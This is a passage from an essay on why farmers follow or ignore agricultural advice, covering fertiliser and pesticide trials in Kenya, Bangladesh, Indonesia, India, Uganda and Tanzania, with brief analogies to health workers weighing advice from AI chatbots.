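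The treatment with the highest yield lost the most money. Comparing half a teaspoon with a whole one shows why. If half a teaspoon per hole costs a farmer 100 shillings, it brings in 136 shillings' worth of maize. A whole teaspoon costs 200 shillings and brings in about 178, so the second half-teaspoon costs 100 shillings and adds only about 42. The comparison is rough because not every farm tried every dose, but the increases in yield show the same pattern.

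The average loss at one teaspoon is small enough to be due to chance, but the loss on the full package is not. Both losses would have been larger for a farmer who sold immediately after harvesting, because Duflo and colleagues valued the maize at the high price it reaches just before the next harvest. They acknowledge that the package may be profitable for farmers who can provide the other inputs it needs.

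If an extension worker in Busia explains the ministry's package perfectly to a client who trusts him and follows it exactly, she still loses, on average, 39 of every 100 shillings she spends on it. A colleague who departed from the official advice might serve her better. Some extension agents did recommend half a teaspoon, which the trials support, but a supervisor who checked only whether staff repeated the official message would have marked them down.

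Few farmers in Busia were using too much fertiliser, since only 24% had used any in the year before the survey. Those who ignored the package avoided a loss, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that half a teaspoon per hole would have added about 1,100 shillings to the income from an average maize plot, more than a month's farm wages. The advice to use fertiliser was right but the recommended amount was wrong, so farmers could not do well by following all of the advice or by ignoring it.

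In roughly a seventh of the trial results, fertilised plots left farmers with less money than unfertilised ones. Education, land, past use of fertiliser and other characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation in returns, and among 61 farmers who took part twice, the earlier return did not predict the later one. This points towards bad seasons rather than farms that fertiliser didn't suit. However, returns measured on such tiny plots are noisy, so the researchers could have missed real differences between farms.

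### A colour chart for rice in Bangladesh

Nearly all rice farmers in Bangladesh use urea, a cheap and heavily subsidised nitrogen fertiliser. It is hard to use well because it escapes quickly into the air and water if the crop does not take it up. Rice gains little from urea in the first three weeks after planting and nothing after flowering. In between, leaf colour shows whether the plants need it, because leaves short of nitrogen turn a lighter green.

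A leaf colour chart is a plastic strip with four panels, from yellowish green to dark green, that a farmer holds against a leaf. *Leaf Color Chart for Managing Nitrogen Fertilizer in Lowland Rice in Bangladesh* (Alam, Ladha and colleagues, 2005) found that the chart raised yields and profits in all six seasons studied, with 8 to 36 farmers. The study left open whether farmers would use the chart properly after a short lesson, without researchers around.

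Islam and Beg (2021), in *Rule-of-Thumb Instructions to Improve Fertilizer Management*, tested this in a randomized trial with about 2,000 farmers in 105 villages. In January 2013, half of them received a chart and an invitation to a training session led by a government extension worker or agriculture officer. Staff from a local charity gave a short refresher a few weeks later. The instructions were:

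- Wait until 21 days after planting, then compare the leaves with the chart.
- If they are too light, apply about 27 kilograms of urea per acre and check again in 10 days.
- If they are dark enough, apply nothing and check again in 5 days.
- Stop after flowering.

This differed a lot from what farmers were doing. Only 12% of the control group waited 21 days, and they applied about 52 kilograms per acre each time.

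Farmers who were offered the chart used about 8% less urea over the season than they would have without it. Their yields did not fall and may have risen by 3 to 7%, depending on the statistical method. The estimated increases in yield and profit were not always statistically significant, and Islam and Beg left the yield gain out of their main cost-benefit calculation. The programme cost $2.60 per farmer and saved $2.39 of urea in a season, so it would pay for itself if farmers kept using the chart for a second season. About half of that saving went to the government, which paid for half of the urea.

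The timing of the reduction is the most useful result. The amount of urea per application fell by 6% in the periods when urea does little good and hardly changed in the period when it helps. There are also signs that farmers applied it slightly more often in the useful period. If they had only learned that they used too much urea, they would probably have cut back throughout the season. In terms of the discernment formula, wrong use fell without a fall in right use. The evidence for this shift is weaker than for the overall saving, because it relies on farmers' memory of dates and Islam and Beg tested nine such outcomes. After they corrected for the number of tests, a fall as large as the one in the low-return periods would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

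The changes in behaviour were also modest. Only 56% of the farmers offered the chart said they had used it, and the share who waited 21 days rose by 4 percentage points, to about 16%. Some farmers missed the training and sent a relative, who may not have explained the chart to them.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the chart. The training included a start date and a smaller dose as well, and Islam and Beg attribute most of the saving to the later start, for which a farmer needs only a calendar. But the date works for the same reason as the chart. She can use it to know when the crop can use nitrogen, and she can check it herself before applying fertilizer.

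### Spraying by the calendar in Indonesia

Indonesia's government gave its rice farmers almost the opposite rule, telling them to spray pesticide on fixed dates whether or not they had a pest problem. The rule was part of BIMAS, or Mass Guidance, a national programme that promoted high-yielding rice from the 1960s. According to Thorburn (2015), *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*, farmers who bought seed on credit had to accept a package that included pesticide. By the mid-1980s the government was spending more than $150 million a year on pesticide subsidies. Some 14,000 field workers visited groups of "contact farmers" every fortnight, and each group was supposed to pass the advice on to another 160 to 320 farmers.

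The spraying helped turn the brown planthopper, a tiny insect that sucks sap from rice, into a pest. The insect had done little damage in tropical Asia before the new varieties arrived. It lays its eggs inside the leaf sheath, where insecticide doesn't reach them, but the spray kills the spiders and other predators that normally eat the eggs and young. A female lays 200 to 400 eggs, and a generation takes 22 days. The population stays the same size if one daughter per female survives to breed, but if spraying lets four survive, it multiplies by 64 in three generations, or a little over two months.

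In 1985 and 1986, planthoppers destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares of rice. Insecticide, the recommended treatment, had made outbreaks more likely. According to *Reducing pesticide risks to farming communities*, researchers had known for some time that overuse of insecticide largely triggered the outbreaks, yet extension services kept recommending it. Thorburn also cites research that found no measurable gain in rice yields from using more insecticide.

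Information about the damage also became less accurate as it moved up the ministry. Local officials did not want to embarrass their superiors, so estimates of crop losses shrank at each level. The scale of the problem became clear only after farmers from President Suharto's home village appealed to his brother. In 1986 Suharto banned 57 pesticide products and began to phase out the subsidies.

The government then tried to use its existing extension system to teach farmers to manage pests with less insecticide. Pest observers and extension workers took a six-day course and were supposed to train the contact farmers. The money ran out after seven months, when the programme had reached less than 10% of the 10,300 farmers it was meant for. Fewer than a quarter of those it reached entered a rice field during the training, and farmers said they had learned little they could use.

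### Teaching farmers to judge when to spray

The replacement, which began in 1989, was the farmer field school. About 25 farmers met weekly for a growing season of around twelve weeks. They often compared two plots, one sprayed according to the ministry's guidelines and the other managed by their own decisions. Each week they counted insects on a sample of plants, drew what they found and discussed what to do. They also put netting over rice plants to see which insects ate the crop and which ate the pests. When a farmer asked what an insect was, the facilitator usually replied with a question.

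Specialists in pest control normally teach an "economic threshold", which is to spray only if

expected loss of grain (kg per hectare) × price per kg > cost of spraying per hectare

If pests are likely to destroy 50 kilograms of rice worth 2,000 rupiah a kilogram, for example, the loss would be 100,000 rupiah, so a farmer should not pay 150,000 rupiah to prevent it. Programme staff found that farmers struggled with this calculation and instead taught an "experience threshold", where farmers would learn from weekly observation when their own fields needed treatment.

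In the early results Thorburn reports, trained farmers went from 2.8 sprays a season to less than one, with slightly higher yields, and pesticide use fell by 60% in the project areas. Over a million farmers had attended the schools by 1999. But officials had picked the farmers who were trained. The government was also withdrawing subsidies and enforcing the pesticide ban in the same years, so spraying would probably have fallen somewhat without the schools.

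Feder, Murgai and Quizon (*Sending Farmers Back to School*, 2003) tried to deal with both problems. They used a 1991 survey of households in Java, taken before any of the villages they analysed had a field school, and a second survey of the same households in 1999. By then 112 households had a graduate, 156 had neighbours who were graduates and might have learned from them, and 52 lived in five villages that still had no school. The researchers compared how much each group had changed.

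| | No school in village | Neighbours of graduates | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rice yield | −15% | −7% | −11% |
| Pesticide spending, 1990/91 (thousand rupiah per hectare) | 66 | 93 | 111 |
| Pesticide spending, 1998/99 (thousand rupiah per hectare) | 177 | 202 | 202 |

Pesticide spending rose by 81% among graduates and by 169% in villages without a school. Much of the schools' apparent advantage comes from graduates having spent more at the start. The increases were 91,000 rupiah per hectare for graduates and 111,000 in villages without a school, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for household and village characteristics and for how long ago each school had taken place, Feder and colleagues found no significant improvement in yields or pesticide spending among graduates or their neighbours.

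They also found a likely reason for the earlier good reports. Before graduates attended, their yields were already growing faster than other farmers', and their pesticide spending was growing more slowly.

The study is too small to show that the schools did nothing. A rough calculation from the spread of the survey answers suggests that, relative to villages without a school, the schools could have cut graduates' spending by as much as about 100,000 rupiah per hectare or raised it by as much as 60,000. The real range is wider because the comparison group came from only five villages. Spending is also an imperfect measure of spraying, since a farmer who switches to a safer but more expensive product will seem to spray more.

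*Does sending farmers back to school have an impact?* (2008) applied a new statistical model to the same households. Van den Berg and Jiggins (2007) critiqued the original studies and concluded that they "appear to be less authoritative than they purport to be." Feder, Murgai and Quizon (2008), in *Investing in Farmers*, replied that none of the criticisms seriously threatened their results. Waddington and White (2014), in *Farmer field schools*, compared two analyses of the Indonesian data and reported that one found short-term gains in rice yields, but neither found a significant effect on farmers' adoption of new practices.

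Waddington and White were summarising a review of more than 500 documents on field schools around the world. In this wider evidence, small projects had better results than large ones. In pest-management projects in China, Pakistan and the Philippines, participants used 23% less pesticide than neighbours who had not attended. Across all types of field school, yields rose by 13% and profits per unit of land by 19%. Most of this evidence was collected from pilots within two years of the training. The only two national programmes that researchers had evaluated, in Indonesia and Vietnam, showed no significant benefit. None of the studies had randomly assigned villages to field schools, and those with a higher risk of bias tended to find larger effects. A later brief from the organisation that published the review, 3ie (2021), also reports lower pesticide use and higher yields and profits on average.

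The difference between pilots and national programmes is plausible. A good field school depends on a facilitator who can run a discussion. Indonesia's national programme needed thousands of facilitators, many of whom had spent their careers giving instructions. Money and materials arrived late, and many farmers missed sessions. Feder and colleagues add that pesticide made up less than 10% of the cost of growing rice, so farmers had little reason to work hard at using less.

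Graduates' neighbours mostly gained nothing, even in the successful projects. A graduate can tell her neighbour to spray less, but she can't easily pass on what she learned from twelve weeks of observing insects. In India, neighbours who had heard about the new methods lacked the confidence to try them. Feder and colleagues recommended a shorter course with more simple decision rules, partly because such rules would spread more easily and depend less on the quality of the trainer.

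Field schools had farmers compare a plot managed with the new methods to a conventional one, which seems to have helped them judge the advice itself. Waddington and White report that participants were more likely to adopt the new methods if that plot had produced higher yields or revenues than the conventional one. Eight of the 13 charities running a project in Nicaragua set up such a comparison. The new methods gave lower profits in six of the eight comparisons, and farmers in the project did not change their pesticide use. This was probably the right decision for most of those farmers, and they could make it because they had seen both plots.

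### Advisers who earn from sales

Some of the people advising farmers to spray also earned money from it. In Indonesia and India, village extension workers acted as go-betweens for pesticide companies, and Waddington and White report that some promoted heavy use because they received commission. In China, the government's plant protection stations started selling pesticide when their operating funds ran short. Indonesia's field-school programme trained pest observers as facilitators, partly because ordinary extension workers were so involved in distributing farm supplies.

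These incentives grew stronger after the national programme ended in 1999. The government deregulated the pesticide trade, and pesticide imports rose from $50 million in 2000 to nearly $300 million in 2012. Thorburn describes companies that gave shopkeepers bonuses for meeting sales targets and rewarded extension workers who promoted their products. The companies also ran their own one-day "Farmer Field Schools". By then, one of an extension worker's main duties was to collect farmers' orders for supplies, which made it easy to cooperate with the sellers. From 2009 the planthopper returned, causing losses that approached or exceeded those of the 1980s.

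No one randomly assigned advisers to earn commission, so these accounts do not show how much commission increased pesticide sales. Thorburn's account of the later years relies largely on his own observations, interviews and small local surveys, because reliable statistics were scarce. Still, the pattern suggests that the ban and the end of subsidies did more to control the planthopper than the field schools did. More than a million farmers had attended the schools, but they were only about 2% of the country's rice farmers and farm workers, and the outbreaks returned once the restrictions on sales ended.

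An adviser who earns a commission on each bottle of insecticide has no reason to mention the fields that don't need spraying, so the same advice may be sound for a farmer with an infestation and wrong for her neighbour. If the insecticide fails, he can sell her a stronger one. Thorburn found that farmers with persistent pests generally tried something more expensive or mixed several products.

### Why a rule can do more than a warning

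A general warning to use less nitrogen can reduce waste, but it does not help the farmer decide where to cut. Suppose 40 of 100 rice plots need nitrogen on a given day, and farmers usually treat all 100. The table compares a warning with a chart that is correct for 90% of the plots that need nitrogen and 90% of those that don't.

| What farmers do | Plots treated that need nitrogen (of 40) | Plots treated that don't (of 60) | Discernment |
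|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every plot | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Hear a warning and treat half the plots at random | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Follow the chart | 36 | 6 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Half follow the chart, half treat every plot | 38 | 33 | 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.4 |

The chart saves more fertiliser than the warning because farmers treat 42 plots instead of 50. It also leaves only 4 plots that need fertiliser untreated, instead of 20. The chart is still worth having if only half the farmers use it, as about half did in Bangladesh. Farmers who already had some idea of which plots needed fertiliser would do better than the random cut in the table. None of the studies here gave some farmers a rule and others only a warning, so the chart's advantage is an inference from how the two work and from the timing of the savings in Bangladesh.

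A rule works like this only if the farmer can see the condition before she acts and the condition is a good sign of whether the input will help. A date on a spraying calendar is easy to see, but it was no guide to the insects in Indonesian farmers' fields. The number of pests and predators on a plant is a much better guide, but farmers needed a season to learn how to interpret it. Feder and colleagues put the cost of a field school at about $49 per farmer, compared with $2.60 for the leaf colour chart and its training.

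Farmers in Indramayu, Indonesia, found a visible condition they could use to decide when to sow rice. Their problem after 1990 was the white stemborer, a moth whose larvae tunnel into rice stems. With help from a field-school coordinator, they tested several remedies and found that moths sprayed with insecticide still laid eggs before they died. They then used light traps and homemade rain gauges to track the moths, which emerged in large numbers after the first heavy rain of the season and died within a week if there was no young rice to lay eggs on. Farmers in the area agreed to sow their seedbeds after the moths' flight. Thorburn reports that stemborers then affected less than 5% of the crop, compared with 25% in neighbouring areas. The comparison was not randomized, but the rule has a clear mechanism, and a farmer could follow it without having attended the school.

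The same distinction applies to warnings about advice from an AI system. "The chatbot can make mistakes" is a "use less" warning. "If it gives a dose, check the dose against the printed table before you tell the mother" refers to something the health worker can see, and she can still use the rest of the answer.

Such a rule is only possible if somebody knows which conditions matter. In Busia, Duflo and colleagues looked for characteristics that would predict where fertiliser paid and found almost none, so they could not have told farmers which fields to leave out. They could, however, offer a better dose. A warning to use less than the official teaspoon would have been a poor substitute for naming that dose, because a farmer who cut back to a quarter of a teaspoon would have earned an average return of about 5%, compared with 36% for one who used half.

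## Distrust: refusing advice that is sound

A farmer may ignore advice because she doubts it, or because she believes it but cannot follow it, like the Kenyan farmer who could not afford the spray for her maize. Better evidence can remove doubt, but it does not lower prices, reduce the risk of a dry season or restock an empty shop.

Distrust is warranted when the source has been wrong or done harm, and unwarranted when the advice is sound and the person has no good reason to doubt it. Cotton farmers in Gujarat, for example, had good reason to doubt dealers who recommended pesticides that no longer worked. Warranted and unwarranted distrust can be hard to tell apart in a single case. If four in ten of a dealer's recommendations work, a farmer who can't tell which four may be sensible to distrust him, but if she ignores all ten she is also under-relying on him, because she misses four good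 pieces of advice.

### Soil tests in Bihar

In 2015 India's government began issuing soil health cards, which report the nutrients in a farmer's soil and how much of each fertiliser to apply. It planned to issue more than 140 million over three years. Fishman, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *Can information help reduce imbalanced application of fertilisers in India*, tested a close copy of the card in Bihar, a state in eastern India, before the national programme started. *Confidence and Information Usage* (Gars, Fishman and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of the same experiment.

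The researchers randomly assigned 32 villages to receive cards and 16 to a comparison group, and sampled 18 households in each village. Field staff took soil from one plot per household in the villages receiving cards, and an agricultural university tested it. In November 2014, a few weeks before farmers sowed their wheat, trained agents delivered the cards by hand and explained them. One side, in Hindi, rated each nutrient as low, medium or high. The other listed doses of urea, potash and diammonium phosphate (DAP), which mainly supplies phosphorus, and gave advice on zinc and sulphur.

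Fishman and colleagues' brief reported no effect on fertiliser use. The later analysis found that farmers with cards applied about 10 kilograms more urea per hectare, an increase of 5%. Following the card exactly would have added about 25 kilograms. Use of DAP and potash did not clearly change. Even the urea result is uncertain, because the team could not get usable soil samples from 79 of the 576 households and did not survey them again. If those farmers differed enough from the rest, the true effect could be zero.

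The card's advice to apply half of the urea at sowing did better. The share of farmers who did so rose by 7 percentage points, from 20%, and this result holds under pessimistic assumptions about the missing farmers. Changing the date costs nothing and lets a farmer keep her usual dose.

### Misunderstanding, cost or confidence?

Many farmers misread the card. In a telephone survey, 74 to 78% of those whose soil lacked a nutrient correctly said that the card recommended the fertiliser for it, but 67 to 68% of those whose soil had enough of the nutrient said the same. That is a discernment score of at most about 0.1. Most farmers seem to have taken a card tailored to their plot as general advice to use more fertiliser. They understood some parts of the card better. Gars and colleagues found that farmers who had used less urea than the card recommended generally knew that they had.

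Cost kept some farmers from applying the recommended dose of the more expensive fertilisers. Among those who applied less than recommended, 38% gave cost as a reason for DAP and 36% for potash, but only 12% for urea, which the government subsidises heavily. Gars and colleagues cite an experiment in Tanzania in which soil-specific advice raised fertiliser use only when farmers received vouchers to buy it.

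The most common reason farmers gave for not using the recommended amount of urea was that they thought their own dose was right. Of those who used less, 72% gave this kind of reason, as did 96% of those who used more.

To study this, Gars and colleagues used a model in which a farmer's dose is a weighted average of the card's figure and her own plan:

dose = α × card + (1 − α) × own plan, where α = ρ(card) ÷ [ρ(card) + ρ(own)]

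Here ρ(card) is how precise she thinks the card is, and ρ(own) is how sure she is of her own plan. Suppose she plans to use 180 kilograms and the card gives 220. If she thinks both figures are equally precise, α is 0.5 and she uses 200. If she is three times as sure of her own figure, α is 0.25 and she uses 190.

The researchers measured this confidence before the cards arrived. Each farmer spread 20 beans over several ranges of urea dose, according to how likely she thought each range was to give the best yield. The fewer ranges she used, the more confident she was. Farmers in the least confident quarter put over 23 percentage points more weight on the card's urea figure than those in the most confident quarter. Farmers who said they had far fewer doubts than their peers put 22 points less weight on it. The results for DAP pointed the same way but were too imprecise to rely on. One weakness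 of the measure is that the beans recorded beliefs about rice while the cards were for wheat, because laboratory delays forced the team to switch crops.

Farmers' trust in extension agents did not predict whether they followed the card. About 60% said they would not trust new information from an agent until they saw clear evidence that it worked, but they responded to the card about as much as the others did. The researchers asked about trust months before delivering the cards, so they may have missed a real effect. Still, it seems a farmer can reject advice without thinking badly of the person who brings it, and making agents more likeable would not address that.

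It is also unclear how much of the advice was right, because the experiment tested whether farmers followed the cards but did not check the advice itself. Following the state's usual practice, the university had calculated every dose for a harvest of four tonnes of wheat per hectare, while the farmers' average was three. A smaller crop needs fewer nutrients, so some farmers who kept to a lower dose may have judged their own fields better than the laboratory did, and the confident farmers may have had good reason to be confident.

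Following only part of the advice could also do harm. The cards were meant to correct a mix that already contained too much urea relative to other fertilisers. Farmers increased the cheap urea but hardly changed the rest, which Gars and colleagues note would worsen the imbalance. *Confidence and information usage* (Gars, Fishman and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports little evidence of sizable effects on fertiliser use, with more sign of change where the advice cost little or nothing to follow.

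### Doubts about fertiliser in Uganda and Tanzania

Farmers in East Africa often suspect that shops sell adulterated fertiliser. If they are right, an extension worker who recommends fertiliser is giving advice that works on a research station but fails on a farm. For *Lemon Technologies and Adoption* (2017), Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues sent undercover shoppers to 129 shops in Uganda to buy urea, and laboratory tests found that it was missing 31% of its nitrogen on average. The researchers also grew maize on 450 plots, using urea diluted to different strengths. They estimated that shop-bought urea and hybrid seed together would earn a farmer an average return of 6.5%, compared with 84% for the genuine products.

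Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues (2021), in *Misperceived quality*, sampled fertiliser from sellers in a farming region of Tanzania and found that it met industry standards. Farmers believed it was adulterated, so they were willing to pay less for it.

| | Uganda | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| Urea samples | 369 | 421 |
| Nitrogen (pure urea has 46%) | 31.8% on average | Under 1% of samples below standard, and only slightly |
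| What farmers believed | 38% of the nitrogen was missing | 2 bags in 10 were bad (2019 survey) |
| Laboratory testing | One laboratory | Two laboratories, with retests |

On these figures, farmers' suspicion was justified in Uganda but not in Tanzania. But the researchers in Tanzania nearly concluded that it was justified there too. *Devil in the details*, by Karachiwalla, Lybbert and colleagues, recounts that an East African laboratory first found large nitrogen shortfalls in the Tanzanian urea, with some samples containing less than 30% nitrogen. The team had also sent a random tenth of the samples to a laboratory in the United States, which found nothing wrong with them. After the first laboratory recalibrated its instruments and repeated the tests, nearly all the samples passed.

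Much the same thing happened to another team in Uganda. Michelson, Gourlay and Wollburg (2022), in *Non-Labor Input Quality and Small Farms in Sub-Saharan Africa*, report that a Ugandan laboratory measured between 20% and 70% nitrogen in that team's urea, while an American laboratory found 46% in nearly all of it. The 70% reading cannot be right, because pure urea is only 46% nitrogen.

Bold and colleagues used a single laboratory, so their result may be an error of the same kind. Other tests of Ugandan urea from about the same time found no shortage of nitrogen. Sellers also have little reason to dilute urea, because it is already cheap and its small, evenly coloured balls make added sand easy to spot. However, Bold and colleagues tested each sample three times, and their laboratory correctly found 46% nitrogen in urea bought from a wholesaler, which counts against a simple calibration fault.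 Their maize plots don't show whether shop urea was diluted, because the researchers grew the maize with urea they had diluted themselves.

The shortfall in Uganda was probably a laboratory error. Michelson led the Tanzanian study and co-wrote both critiques, so she has an interest in the dispute, but the retests that support her side come from several teams. Ugandan farmers' average guess was close to the laboratory's figure, but this is weak evidence that the figure was right, because farmers in Tanzania also suspected urea that was fine.

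Some suspicion of other products is warranted. Bold and colleagues estimated from maize yields that less than half of the "hybrid" seed in Ugandan shops was genuine, and the criticism of the nitrogen tests does not apply to that estimate. In Tanzania, 15% of DAP samples and 63% of samples of another fertiliser, calcium ammonium nitrate, fell below standard, though the average nitrogen shortfall was only 6 or 7%. Tests of glyphosate, a common weedkiller, have found more serious problems. Michelson and colleagues report in their review that farmers' worries about local glyphosate did not predict its quality, so although the farmers were right that some of it was poor, their suspicion could not help them avoid it.

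### How noisy harvests keep a false belief alive

A farmer who uses good urea for years might be expected to notice that it works. Bold and colleagues explain why she may not. Her harvest depends on the quality of the fertiliser, but also on rain, soil and seed, and she sees only the total. Bayes' rule gives the most that she can learn from one harvest:

odds that the urea is good, after the harvest = odds before × (chance of this harvest with good urea ÷ chance of this harvest with bad urea)

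On the researchers' plots, each percentage point of nitrogen missing from the urea reduced the harvest by about 49 kilograms of maize per hectare with ordinary seed. The shortfall they reported, about 14 points, would reduce it by about 700 kilograms. Suppose harvests also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1,000 kilograms, and a farmer initially thinks the urea is as likely to be good as bad.

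| What she harvests | Her belief that the urea is good |
|---|---|
| Before any harvest | 50% |
| One harvest at the average for good urea | 56% |
| One harvest 1,000 kg below that average | 39% |
| Twelve harvests at the average for good urea | 95% |

With one maize crop a year, she would need twelve years to become 95% sure, even if she reasoned perfectly, remembered every harvest and kept buying. Bold and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using the yields from their plots. They calculated that farmers would soon notice heavily diluted urea, but that with the moderate shortfalls the laboratory reported, most would still be unsure after several seasons.

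This explains why learning is slow, but a perfect reasoner would still learn the truth eventually. Hoel, Michelson and colleagues (2024), in *Misattribution prevents learning*, suggest that real farmers may never do so because they blame the fertiliser for harvests that failed for other reasons. Suppose that two seasons in ten are poor because of the weather, and that a farmer blames each one on a bad bag of fertiliser. After ten years she will think that two bags in ten are bad, and after thirty years she will still think so, with more confidence. Tanzanian farmers also believed, on average, that two bags in ten were bad, though nobody has shown that they reached the figure in this way.

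The fertiliser's appearance also misleads farmers. More than 30% of the fertiliser sampled in Tanzania was clumped, powdery or dirty, but this had no relation to its nitrogen content. Farmers can see clumps before they buy, just as a rice grower can see the colour of a leaf, but clumps don't indicate whether the urea will work. Rumour probably adds to the problem. The Tanzanian team looked into several newspaper articles about bad fertiliser and found that the reporters had relied on rumours, not tests.

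Distrust also prevents the experience that might correct it. A farmer who trusts bad fertiliser may find out by using it. But about 40% of the farmers in a later Tanzanian survey had never bought fertiliser, so they could not learn about it from their own harvests.

The outcome of an illness, like the size of a harvest, depends on more than the quality of the advice. If a health worker gives a child the correct treatment on a chatbot's advice, the child may still get worse, and the worker may blame the chatbot. She would learn more about whether the advice was sound from comparing it with a treatment guideline than from one child's outcome.

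### Telling farmers that the urea was good

*Restoring Trust* (Michelson, Magomba and Maertens, 2024) tested whether simply telling Tanzanian farmers about the laboratory results would change their minds. Farmers there had reason to distrust institutions in general. In national surveys, many people thought corruption was widespread, and only half of the fertiliser dealers in the study had the legally required licence. But the same farmer often gave different markets different ratings for their fertiliser, and tended to worry less about larger markets. This suggests that farmers suspected local shops of tampering more than they suspected importers or the government.

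The researchers worked with Sokoine University of Agriculture, a public university well known and trusted in the area. They randomly assigned half of the roughly 100 markets in Morogoro region to receive posters and pamphlets about the good test results. In 74 nearby villages, staff also held public meetings with local extension officers to explain the results and answer questions. A separate team did the interviews, so that farmers would be less inclined to tailor their answers to please the people who had run the meetings.

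Before the meetings, 77% of farmers had some concern about the quality of urea. The programme reduced that share by about a tenth. Farmers had expected about 2 bags in ten to be bad, and that number fell by 0.6. The share of farmers buying urea rose by 10 percentage points, from 37%, and the amount they used rose by 5.6 kilograms per acre, or about 46%. Much of the change came from people who had never used fertiliser before.

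These are large effects for one meeting and some posters, and they are hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which about 40% of farmers had bought urea in the previous season, whether or not they had concerns about it. Distrust could have reduced buying without showing up in this comparison if, for example, farmers who buy often also have more opportunities to become suspicious. The survey does show that most farmers who had no doubts about urea still didn't buy it, so money, distance or risk must have mattered more to them.

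The meetings may also have worked for reasons that had little to do with trust. When a respected university sends staff to a village to talk about urea, people may take it as a recommendation to buy some. The follow-up telephone survey missed a third of the farmers, though about equally in both groups.

More than half of the farmers who received the programme were still worried afterwards. Some of that doubt was reasonable, because the tests were about three years old by then and a farmer who thinks her dealer tampers with the bags can fairly ask about this year's stock. Disagreement within villages also grew, because only some people changed their minds.

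Buying urea did not necessarily leave every farmer better off. The laboratory had tested whether the bag contained what the label promised, but a farmer also needs to know whether using it will be profitable. Michelson and colleagues found no significant change in maize yields, though they measured yields in only 29 villages and could easily have missed a gain. Their earlier review cites Tanzanian evidence that fertiliser raised returns only for farmers who also dealt with a shortage of sulphur in the soil. The programme slightly reduced purchases of ammonium sulphate, a fertiliser that contains sulphur. A true message about one product can therefore draw money away from another that the field needs.

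Dealers could pay for tests themselves and advertise the results, but those in the untreated markets said they would pay an average of about $20 for a certificate from the university. That is less than the price of a single nitrogen test in East Africa, which was between $27 and $60 in 2021. Michelson's group has also built a phone app that uses machine learning to detect foreign material in a photograph of urea, so that farmers can check it before buying, but they would then have to decide whether to trust the app.

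### Does admitting limits lower trust?

An adviser may worry that clients will stop listening if he admits that his advice has limits. The model from Bihar partly supports this worry. In the model, a farmer gives less weight to advice that she thinks is less precise. Suppose she plans to use 180 kilograms, the card's recommendation is 220, and she considers the two equally precise. She will use 200 kilograms. If an agent tells her that the recommended dose assumes a four-tonne harvest, and she halves her estimate of the card's precision, she will use about 193 kilograms.

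That is probably an improvement for a farmer who harvests three tonnes, because the agent has lost some influence over her that the card did not justify. A farmer who does harvest four tonnes now has a reason to follow the card more closely.

By the same reasoning, admitting a fault can raise trust when people already believe something worse. Farmers in Morogoro thought that two bags of urea in ten were bad. Telling them that about one sample in a hundred fell slightly short would have given them a reason to trust urea more. Truthfully telling a health worker that an AI tool is wrong one time in ten should make her more cautious if she thought it was never wrong, and less cautious if she thought it was wrong half the time.

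People may not react as the model predicts. Some may take an admission as a sign of incompetence, whatever figure comes with it, while others may trust the adviser more for being honest. Neither the Bihar nor the Tanzanian experiment varied how much the adviser admitted, so they provide only indirect evidence.

The Tanzanian trial offers a hint that farmers can handle a claim with clear limits. Farmers who were told that urea was good bought more of it but not more of the other fertilisers, although the trial may have been too small to detect a modest increase in those. Not buying more was the right response for calcium ammonium nitrate, which had often failed its tests.

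A vague admission is more likely to do damage than a specific one. If an extension worker says only that some fertiliser is bad, a farmer who already blames fertiliser quality for poor harvests can blame it for the next one too. If the worker says that the urea passed its tests but that calcium ammonium nitrate is often about 6% short of nitrogen, the farmer has no new reason to doubt the urea and knows roughly how much the shortfall in the other product matters.

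## How warnings about limits are lost as advice is passed on

Even a precise warning helps only the people who hear it. Suppose an extension worker tells a farmer that the urea in her market passed its tests but that calcium ammonium nitrate often falls short. The farmer tells her sister, who tells a neighbour. By then the message may have become "the fertiliser is fine" or "the fertiliser is bad", and the neighbour doesn't know which fertiliser to worry about. The message has lost its reliability information, which a listener needs to judge how far to trust a claim.

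Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, measured how much information about a message's reliability is lost when one person repeats the message to another.

### One person repeats a forecast to another

The researchers recorded short spoken forecasts about house prices in an American city and the revenue of an American retailer. They left out the names, New York and Walmart, so that people could not look up the answer or rely on what they already thought. The recordings varied the claim (a rise or a fall) and whether the speaker sounded reliable or unreliable. Some scripts were identical except for words such as "definitely" or "possibly" and a statement of high or low confidence. In others, the unreliable speaker also hesitated, cited poor sources and admitted to having no relevant expertise.

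Next, 540 people in the United States listened to a forecast on each topic and recorded voice messages passing the forecasts on. One in ten could win $20, and their chance of winning was higher the closer their message came to changing listeners' beliefs as much as the original did. They were told to pass on everything they thought would affect those beliefs, so leaving out the speaker's doubts could lower their chance of winning.

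Finally, 1,510 listeners heard either the original forecasts or relayed versions. They said what they thought the original speaker had predicted and how likely the prediction was to be roughly right. They also estimated the outcome themselves, before and after listening.

If a message preserves the claim, people who hear about a predicted rise should answer very differently from people who hear about a predicted fall. The researchers measured this gap, and the gap between reliable and unreliable forecasts, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary.

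| Gap in listeners' beliefs | After the original | After one relay | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker predicted (rise or fall) | 1.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| How reliable the prediction was | 1.18 | 0.12 | 10% |

One relay therefore removed about 36% of the claim and 90% of the reliability information. The paper's text gives the losses as 34% and 91%, but this small discrepancy does not change the result.

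The transcripts show a similar pattern. Between 87 and 95% of the relayed messages contained the claim, depending on who classified them, but only 30 to 45% contained anything about its reliability. Lack of time does not seem to be the reason. Even among the longest tenth of the messages, which were about as long as the originals, fewer than 30% mentioned reliability. People who talked for longer mostly gave more of the speaker's arguments. The messages that did mention reliability still tended to leave out many of the original signs of it.

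Reliability information was still lost when speakers stated their confidence as a number. In another version of the experiment, speakers predicted a change of, say, 8% and said they were either 90% or 10% confident. About half of the relayed messages mentioned reliability, and a quarter repeated the confidence figure. The loss of the claim fell to 13%, but the loss of reliability information was still 89%. The confidence figures had made reliability much clearer to people who heard the original, so people who heard a relayed message without them missed more. An AI tool's confidence percentage informs the health worker who reads it, but her client may never hear it.

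### Weak claims gain credence and strong ones lose it

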